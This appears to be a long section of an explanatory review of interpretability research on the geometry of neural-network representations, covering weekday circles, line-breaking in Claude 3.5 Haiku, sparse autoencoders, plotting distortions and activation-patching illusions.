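In a made-up text, compared with chance, the name of each season occurs three times as often near itself, equally often near the neighbouring seasons, and a third as often near the opposite season. The base-3 logarithms of these ratios give scores of 1, 0 and −1. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for spring, summer, autumn and winter have dot products equal to these scores. Every other exact solution is a rotated or mirrored copy of these vectors, so the seasons always lie on a circle in order.

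The general condition is that the score of two words depends only on the interval between them, so that March and May score the same as August and October. Karkada and colleagues show that real text comes close to this for months and years. They prove that for a cycle the coordinates are then waves:

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

where θ is the time of year as an angle. The first two coordinates draw a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. If the score falls off exponentially with the interval, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

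√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

for a large number of words, where σ sets how slowly the score falls. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first. Historical years have no cycle to close, so their curve has two loose ends, but it ripples in the same way. The ripples are useful, because a reader of the embedding can pin down the year more exactly with each faster wave. These predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal embeddings of large language models.

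Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings with a moderate number of coordinates. Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words too. If "snow" and "skiing" often appear with January and February, those two months will end up close together even if no sentence mentions both.

A model that had learned only which words occur together would therefore arrange the months in a circle even if it could not do calendar arithmetic, so finding the circle is not evidence that the model's decisions depend on it.

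### Fitting a curve to the embeddings and another to the answers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested that dependence in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of question. Two are cyclic ("What day is four days after Monday?" and the same for months), and two are sequential (which letter comes one or two after another, and how old Bob is if he is some years older than Alice). They fitted the curves as follows:

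1. Run every question through the model and record its embedding at the last word of the question, in layer 28 of 32.
2. Keep the 64 directions in which these embeddings vary most.
3. Average the embeddings of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point for each day, month, letter or age.
4. Draw a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through these points in order, and close it into a loop for days and months.

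They then fitted a second curve to the model's answers. An answer here is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. When the right answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Averages of these lists also form a loop in calendar order. To measure how far apart two lists p and q are, the researchers used the Hellinger distance,

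d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which takes the square root of every probability first. Finally, they compared distances between embeddings with distances along the curve of answers. The table gives the correlations.

| Concept | Along the curve of embeddings | Straight line between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

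The straight-line figures show that ordinary distance is a poor guide to how differently the model answers, especially for ages. The near-perfect figures for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look. Both age curves pass through the same ages in the order the researchers supplied, and each gets longer by roughly one step per year. Distances along two such curves will correlate strongly whenever the steps are fairly even, whatever the curves' shapes.

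### Steering along the curve

Interventions are a better test. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the embedding in 50 steps from the average for one answer to the average for another, once along the fitted curve and once in a straight line, and let the model finish its computation from each step. Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

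They summed how far the answers strayed from the curve of natural answers along the way. They also ran the experiment in reverse, picking a path along the curve of answers and using a computer to search for embeddings that would produce it. The search started from a straight line. An R² of 1 would mean the path it found lay exactly on the fitted curve of embeddings.

| Concept | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | R², path found in reverse | R², straight line |
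|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

All the differences were significant (p < 0.001), but the first comparison isn't quite fair. The straight path replaced the entire embedding, including anything else the model had stored there about the question, while the curved path changed only the 64 chosen directions. Overwriting more may account for some of the straight path's extra straying. The reverse experiment avoids this problem because it compares both paths within the same 64 directions, and its search did not use the curve of embeddings. It is the study's strongest evidence that the curve matters to the output, although the match for ages is loose.

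The same approach works on surfaces. In one task, the researchers assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The embeddings of the 25 words formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions across the grid, with little change up or down. The grid was invented for the experiment, so the model can't have learned this arrangement from its training text. The word statistics that explain the shape for months therefore can't explain every shape.

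The effect was easier to see in a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. When the researchers steered along the curve of car positions, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line, it blurred and then jumped to its destination. The study also reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves in this model, compared with 0.06 for straight lines, but the researchers calculated the "answers" here as probabilities from the embeddings' distances to points on the curve. The frames are better evidence because they are the model's direct output.

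### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

A spline through the seven weekdays also includes the points between them, whether or not the model ever uses those points. Someone looking at the circle would probably take the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday to mean Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this reading, since early times of day shifted a weekday's embedding towards the previous day and late times towards the next.

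Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this reading, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the day's embedding around the fitted circle at constant speed. When they did this in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also measured how strongly a small push in any direction at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days and stayed weak directly inwards and outwards from each, so the regions of weak effect form seven spokes.

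For sentences giving one of 22 clock times, 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the plane of the weekday circle. The rest moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as adding "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the model completed "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving Wednesday along the circle barely affected the predicted hour. A change of the same size off the circle, taken from the difference between sentences with late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the embeddings of weekdays formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

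So a person who reads the circle as a clock face gets the order of the days right but misinterprets the gaps between them. The result is consistent with the steering experiments, because Gupta and colleagues also saw a smoother response when they intervened in layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked. Only four of the 32 layers come after it, so the smooth change there may reflect how the model blends two answers it is about to give more than how it represents time.

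### Deciding when to end a line

A character count can have 150 values, compared with seven for the days of the week, and the points on its curve are much closer together. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) follows such a count through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, to a decision. Geometry comes closest to explaining a whole computation in this case.

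The task is to continue text wrapped to a fixed width. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. This is difficult because a language model receives text as tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words with no record of their length. The model has to work out the current line's character count, compare it with the width of earlier lines to find the space left, and check whether a word it hasn't yet written will fit.

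**Counting.** For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the embeddings in layer 2. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear formula can still predict the count from the embedding with R² = 0.985, so accurate linear prediction does not show that a concept lies on a line. To test whether the model uses the curve, they removed the six dimensions, which worsened its predictions mainly where a line break came next. Replacing the average embedding for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

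The width of the line lies on a second curve, and attention heads compare the count with it. These parts of the network take the dot product of a vector from the current token with a vector from each earlier token, then copy information mostly from the highest-scoring tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

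A simplified version shows why this needs a curve. Suppose a count of i is at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and a width of k is at 2k degrees. If the count is rotated forward by 10 degrees, their dot product is cos(2(k − i − 5)°), which is highest when five characters are left. On a straight line, the product would be i × k, which doesn't peak at a fixed number of characters left.

| Count | Width | Characters left | Product on a line | Dot product on the circle |
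|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 150 | 105 | 6,750 | −0.94 |
| 145 | 150 | 5 | 21,750 | 1.00 |

The circle gives the same signal at any width when five characters are left, but no threshold on the straight-line products would separate the second and fourth rows from the third. The real model uses several heads with different offsets. One of these heads alone responds about equally to 5 and 17 characters left, and the others distinguish the two cases.

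**Fitting the next word.** Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions. Whether the word fits depends on the difference between the two, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the line should break from cases where it should continue. On real text, a boundary derived from averages ranked a place with a line break above one without in 91% of pairs.

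This account also led the researchers to predict that putting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count, because the heads that find the previous line break also respond to "@@" in some computer code, where it marks a new starting point. Inserting it did disrupt the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mostly symbols from code. Ideally, an explanation helps predict mistakes on unusual inputs, as this one did. But the researchers had spent months studying the model, and they based the prediction on the heads' other behavior as well as the curves.

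The explanation also has gaps. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles multi-token words. They had no geometric description of how it chooses the next word.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves when it looked for the count in seven models that anyone can download. A linear formula recovered the count well in most of them, with an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B but only 0.36 in GPT-2, which also rarely broke lines in the right place. The signal peaked in later layers than it did in Claude. T-Tech did not intervene on the curves, so its results show that the curves exist but not whether these models use them.

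Every step of a computation can be seen only in much smaller networks. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a network whose embeddings have only two numbers, so ordinary plots show them completely. Whenever a plus sign appears in a string of numbers, the network must repeat the last even number. The embeddings of even numbers spread out across the plane, where the network can distinguish them, while those of odd numbers, which it never has to retrieve, bunch together. The arrangement can be read as a procedure, but only because the task and the network were designed to be very small.

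### One curve under 23 labels

Researchers knew to look for weekdays and character counts. They usually use sparse autoencoders to find unfamiliar concepts, but these tend to split a curve into pieces.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose a circle has radius 1 and the dictionary has directions for up, down, left and right. A point at 45 degrees is 0.71 of "up" plus 0.71 of "right", a total of 1.41. If the dictionary also had a direction pointing straight at that point, the total would be 1. The penalty keeps this total small, so training favours a separate direction for each part of the circle over a few directions that describe the whole.

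Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In compact capture, a few features together span the curve, and all are active at every point. In shattering, each feature covers only its own stretch. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches of different sizes. They trained five designs of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to a particular last digit, and so switched on once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

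The labels then describe the pieces. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same research, one feature on a temperature curve has the label "Cold weather and its effects" and another is about extreme heat. A reader could guess that those two belong together. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a harder case, a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder needs 23 features to rebuild this curve. Their labels describe things such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, human evolutionary history, and the sides of triangles, and none mentions rhyme or sound.

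Seventeen of the labels concern words or fragments containing the letters "or", so the list is less random than it first looks. A reader would probably conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the features were about spelling. The post includes no experiment on whether the model uses this curve when it writes verse, so the example compares two descriptions of some embeddings and does not explain any decision.

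One remedy is to group the features that represent pieces of the same curve. Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that pieces of one curve need not do so. They instead grouped features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each is active. This recovered known curves for temperature and colour, and revealed a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach "a workaround, not a solution", and they compared the grouping methods on only nine features from three curves.

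Gurnee and colleagues take a more favorable view of the separate features. Ten features covered the curve of 150 character counts and reconstructed it closely, and dictionaries of different sizes divided it in much the same places. The team had first tried to find the mechanism without a sparse autoencoder but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The features revealed those quantities, and the team could then use the curve to describe many tangled interactions between features as one rotation. They call the extra effort of understanding a model through fragments a "complexity tax".

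### Is geometry the right place to look?

Researchers at Goodfire argue that nobody can fully understand a neural network's computation without knowing what form its representations take, because the computation takes in representations and produces new ones. They compare this to trying to work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. On their view, curves and surfaces are the network's data structures, and many failures of older methods come from treating them as straight lines. For instance, steering with a single feature pushes an embedding off its curve. The researchers also accept that finding the shapes is "only half the battle", because one still has to learn what the network does with them.

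The line-breaking study supports this argument well because the researchers know both the curves and what the model does with them. For most other curves, researchers have found the structure but don't yet know how the model computes with it.

The choice of examples is a bigger worry. Weekdays, months, ages and positions in a line all have an order that people already knew, and researchers used that knowledge to fit the curves. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the answers in their tasks are values of the concept, so its structure appears directly in the output. They leave open whether anything similar holds for a model's tendency to refuse requests or flatter its users. Gurnee and colleagues expect their method to be difficult to apply to concepts that nobody can put on a scale. A loan decision or a medical diagnosis may depend on dozens of such concepts.

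Smooth steering shows that an embedding's position on a curve affects the output, but not that people understand the output better. Wurgaft, Gurnee and Bhalla and their colleagues report no experiment in which people saw a curve and then predicted what the model would do. There is some reason to expect curves to help, since participants in Ross and colleagues' study struggled with rotation on a straight scale. But even for the circle of weekdays, which is about as simple as a curve can be, the obvious reading of the gaps was wrong.

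## When visible geometry misdescribes the computation

A reader of the weekday circle can misjudge the gaps between the days, but the model's answers do depend on the circle. A worse mistake is to explain an answer by the most visible pattern in an embedding space when a different pattern determines it. Researchers usually look first for whatever makes the embeddings differ most, which works only if the largest differences are also the ones that matter most for the network's output.

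### An easy question and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this assumption on networks whose tasks they controlled completely. In the simplest experiment, each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros, and a four-layer network computed two features of it. The easy feature was whether one particular number was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other numbers was odd. The remaining 27 numbers were noise.

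The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new inputs, using the same readout for both. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, reports that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last embedding and the hard answer for about 5%. Variance is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean, and an answer's share is the part one can predict from that answer alone.

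The weak pattern was no less important to the output. For each question, the researchers computed the difference between the typical embeddings for "yes" and "no", then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could flip the network's answer to either question on every test input, and it changed the answers to the other question only when the multiple was extremely large. The hard question needed a smaller multiple.

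The imbalance has two main causes. Networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to keep more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rarity has a similar effect. Features present in 10% of the inputs took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly.

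The bias has no simple correction, because it is sometimes reversed. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, even though it had learned colour first.

A linear classifier could recover the easy answer from the last embedding of an untrained network with random weights at least 98% of the time. Finding that answer in a trained network is therefore no evidence that training put it there. Similarly, good labels for sparse autoencoder features were no evidence of learned concepts.

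### How a plot hides the deciding feature

Researchers often plot embeddings along their first two principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary most. Suppose a network classifies each photograph as day or night and the animal in it as a husky or a wolf. Its embedding also records whether the photograph is upright or sideways, which neither classification uses. All eight combinations are equally common.

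| Property | Value in embedding | Variance | Share of variance | Readout weight | Resulting logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day or night | 3 or −3 | 9 | 64% | 2 | 6 or −6 |
| Upright or sideways | 2 or −2 | 4 | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| Husky or wolf | 1 or −1 | 1 | 7% | 6 | 6 or −6 |

The plot would capture 93% of the variance and show four tight groups, each with as many huskies as wolves. The network tells the two animals apart perfectly, but someone looking at the plot would conclude that it could not. The readout makes up for a small coordinate with a large weight, as it did after the rescaling of the cat and dog photos.

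The trained network behaved in the same way. Its first two components showed two clusters that matched the easy answer exactly. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than guessing on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat guessing on the hard question. A good check on any such plot is to keep only what it shows, run the rest of the network, and see which tasks the network can still do.

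Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Representational similarity analysis lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two networks and correlates the lists. With squared distances, the photograph network has a correlation of 0.91 with a network that contains only the day coordinate, and 0.10 with one that contains only the husky coordinate. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, where a network that answered both questions looked very much like one that answered only the easy question. Some networks trained on hard questions looked more like networks trained on easier questions about the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard questions.

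Lampinen and colleagues still consider such analysis useful. The easy feature controls some of the network's answers. Strong features also affect later learning. When they trained new classifiers on these embeddings to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature, as long as both were good predictors.

They worry that a field that studies whatever is easiest to detect may never notice the rest. Interventions don't solve this, because researchers normally intervene on directions they have already found. A strong intervention can also mask other causes, so the direction may look like the only one that matters. They recommend starting with a full list of what the system does and checking that the known directions account for all of it. In the network with two questions, this check would immediately reveal that something was missing,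 but it is much harder to do for a language model.

In principle, a computation can leave no readable geometry. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate result is unreadable without the key. Lampinen and colleagues use it as an extreme case, but note that it is too slow for many practical uses and suggest that such inefficiency may push trained networks towards simpler arrangements.

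### Clusters that the plot creates

A plot of two principal components omits the other directions but shows true positions along the two it keeps. Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, distort the space to keep near neighbours together. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, Offert (2017) argues that any picture of a high-dimensional space is already an interpretation, because someone first had to reduce its dimensions.

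After full neural collapse, for example, ten class means are all equally far apart, but a plane can hold at most three equidistant points. Every two-dimensional plot of the ten means must therefore place some classes closer together than others. If "husky" lands beside "wolf", a reader will naturally think that the network represents them as similar, although their means are no closer in the embedding space than those of any other pair.

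t-SNE adds distortions of its own. For each point i, it turns distances into a measure of closeness,

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²)

and then arranges the points on the page so that their closeness there, proportional to 1 / (1 + distance²), matches these values as well as possible. The method chooses σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.

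Suppose neighbouring points are 1 apart in one cluster and 10 apart in another. With σ at 1 and 10, the exponential is e^(−1/2), or 0.61, in both cases, so the clusters will look about equally wide although one is ten times as wide as the other. Gaps between clusters are also unreliable. With σ = 1, points 20 apart get e^(−200) and points 200 apart get e^(−20,000). Both values are practically zero, so the difference in distance has almost no effect on the plot. With a low perplexity, the layout depends on only a handful of neighbours for each point, and chance clumps in data with no real clusters can appear as separate groups.

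UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours with a strength of

exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

where d is the distance to the neighbour, ρ is the distance to the very nearest one, and σ again varies from point to point. The nearest neighbour always gets the full strength of 1, however far away it is, so an isolated point can end up beside a cluster it has little to do with. UMAP then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart, which can open a gap in a continuous band where the data are slightly thinner.

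These methods can also hide a feature that the network uses to make its decision. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, when there was only one easy question, t-SNE showed the answer to the hard question somewhat better than principal components did. After they added enough easy questions, the answer to the hard question became difficult to find, while the answers to the easy questions formed extremely clear clusters.

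Someone who sees an interesting cluster in a plot can check it by redrawing the plot with other settings and random starts, plotting random points the same way, and measuring the cluster's distances in the full embedding space. Only the last check can show that the cluster exists outside the plot.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

People who explain a network through its strongest directions in effect replace it with a simpler model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) built such models and tested whether they still matched the originals on new kinds of data.

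The researchers first trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict the type of a closing bracket whose partner was at least 10 positions back. An attention head in the second layer finds the partner by comparing vectors of 32 numbers. They reduced these vectors to the directions in which the vectors varied most on the training data, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

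A four-dimensional simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model "deviates considerably". On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. An eight-dimensional simplified model did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

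The researchers could partly explain the failures. A bracket and its partner always have matching depths, and the strongest directions encoded whether a depth was odd or even. That was often enough for familiar strings, but new strings required finer distinctions that the simplified model had lost. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have found a rough version of the rule and underestimated what the network could do.

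A simplification can also make the network look more accurate than it is. Another simplification forced the head to use only the bracket with the highest score. It matched the original well except on the deepest strings, where it did slightly better, so a person relying on it would have missed some of the network's mistakes.

The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one head at a time. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the new languages than on Java (p ≤ 0.005), and the gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that seems to copy such words reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the new languages.

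The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, and there was no visible gap for Java code nested more deeply than the training data. Simplified models therefore don't always fail on new data, but good agreement on familiar data can't show whether they will. Researchers need to test them on unfamiliar data too. These were small models, and simplifying several heads at once might widen the gaps.

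### Three runs of the same translation model

Even an accurate geometric description may apply only to one training run. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, trained six transformers to translate into English. Three were reruns of the same Russian-to-English model with different random starts. The other three were trained on Slavic languages, Indo-European languages, and a wider mixture, respectively. They tested all six models on the same 19,425 Russian-English sentence pairs.

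They split each embedding into an exact sum of vectors, according to where in the network each part came from. One vector, for instance, held what the model had taken from the source sentence, and another held the constants stored in its layers. For each vector they computed two indicators: its length relative to the full embedding, and its cosine similarity with the full embedding. They then compared many pairs of saved versions of each model to see whether changes in an indicator went with changes in translation quality.

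Over the whole test set, the geometric measures often correlated with translation quality. For the cosine of the source-sentence vector, the absolute correlation was between 0.68 and 0.72 in all three reruns. For individual sentences, using a quality score better suited to them, it was only 0.14 to 0.18. The geometry therefore reflected how good the model was in general, but revealed little about why it translated a particular sentence well or badly, which is what an explanation of a decision has to show.

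Results also varied between reruns. For the constants, the correlation with overall quality was about 0.10 in one rerun and 0.41 in another, and some pairs of reruns developed less similar geometry over training than models trained on different languages did. Mickus and Vázquez tested whether the reruns were more alike than other pairs of models. Six of ten tests showed this with one way of splitting the embeddings, but none of six did with another.

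Length and angle are crude measures, and the reruns may have had more in common in other respects. Variation between runs does not invalidate an explanation of one model's decision, but it undermines the common inference from a pattern in one well-known model to a claim about how transformers work. Researchers can check that inference by retraining the model from a different random start.

### Which parts of the geometry do models share?

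In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which seems to contradict these results. According to the hypothesis, the embeddings of different networks become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even if one processes pictures and the other text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated embeddings, and this false similarity grows with the number of coordinates. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

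To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture's embedding was paired with the embedding of an unrelated text. They found the best match between layers again, repeated this many times, and took a threshold c that shuffled data rarely exceeded. A real score s then became

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s was below c. A raw score of 0.30 shrinks to 0.125 if the threshold is 0.20, but only to about 0.29 if the threshold is 0.02.

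After this correction, the apparent convergence in measures of the whole arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were nearest to a given item, but not on how far away they were. Chance has little effect on agreement about neighbours. With 1,000 items and 10 neighbours each, unrelated networks share on average only 10/999, or about 1%, of their neighbours, however many coordinates they have.

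*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour measure was local and used only which items were linked, while the measures of the whole arrangement also used numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that uses only links. For each network, it connects all the items with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length, and then counts how many links two networks share. More capable networks shared more of these links too, even after correction.

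They then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the two networks agreed about its length,

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled lengths and a smaller τ is stricter. As τ fell, both agreement and the trend with capability weakened. The strictest setting proves little, however. With τ = 1, a link twice as long in one network as in the other keeps a weight of 0.5. With τ = 0.0001, a difference of 1% reduces the weight to practically zero, and a score near zero leaves no room for a trend. The results at milder settings, together with Gröger and colleagues' separate finding about distances, are better evidence.

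These findings are consistent with the translation models, since lengths and angles are among the things networks share least. They also suggest that a list of nearest examples is more likely to carry over from one model to another than the distances to those examples. But agreement between networks doesn't show that their decisions depend on what they share. Lampinen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for convergence. Networks may face constraints that lead them to similar solutions, or the easiest features may dominate every network's embeddings, whether or not those features matter most to its computations.

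### A patch that works through an unused direction

Interventions that test whether a decision depends on a direction can also mislead. In activation patching, a common intervention, the experimenter runs a model on one input, stores part of an embedding, and inserts it while the model processes another input. If the output changes as expected, the experimenter would naturally conclude that this part of the embedding carries the information.

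Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how visible geometry can misdescribe the computation in a network with three hidden numbers. The network turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Only the third number contributes to the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second is always zero.

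| Case | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch is along (1, 1, 0), a direction that combines the first two numbers. The inputs differ along this direction only because their first numbers differ, but the patch spreads that difference over both numbers. This changes the second number to 2, a value it never has for a real input, which changes the output. An experimenter who saw only the outputs would think that (1, 1, 0) carried x.

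Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They trained one such direction in a feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

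| Patch | Lead reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect later computation. For the residual stream, the researchers used the part that cannot affect three important attention heads. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the direction's effect in the feed-forward layer but little of its effect in the residual stream. Patching the whole feed-forward layer shifted the output slightly toward the correct name, so the layer's ordinary activity does not carry the information that the trained direction seemed to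 reveal.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction, and patching it had an even stronger effect. The random weights had learned nothing about names, so a strong patching effect can't be evidence that the trained layer had learned about them. They tested the original direction on sentences with new names and places, so overfitting doesn't explain its effect.

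Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the training method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as an ordinary result of how networks spread information over many numbers. They argue that removing the disconnected part is an unfair test because even the good direction in the small network, (0, 0, 1), fails it. The part of that direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

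That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling this one to that length gives hidden numbers of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the good direction passes. The bad direction passes too, because its connected part points the same way. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also note that the network's split into working and unused directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden numbers swaps the roles of the two directions.

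Wu and colleagues are more convincing about the size of the effect. The patch changed 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve one answer's tiny lead over another without changing the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three parts that each removed half of the lead would reverse it. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also found that patching the feed-forward layer changed about 4% of answers, while patching the residual stream changed 70%. The two sides therefore agree about where the model stores the order of the names, and disagree mainly about what to call a patch that works elsewhere.

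The two groups also disagree about experiments on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They think this helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model produce one particular answer. They suggest training on many facts and testing on others.

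Patching the whole component is a simple control that does not depend on how one splits a direction, and it clearly separated the two cases in GPT-2 Small. Experimenters can also check whether the patched embedding resembles any that real inputs produce. Steering along a curve of average embeddings is more likely to meet this condition than using a freely trained direction.
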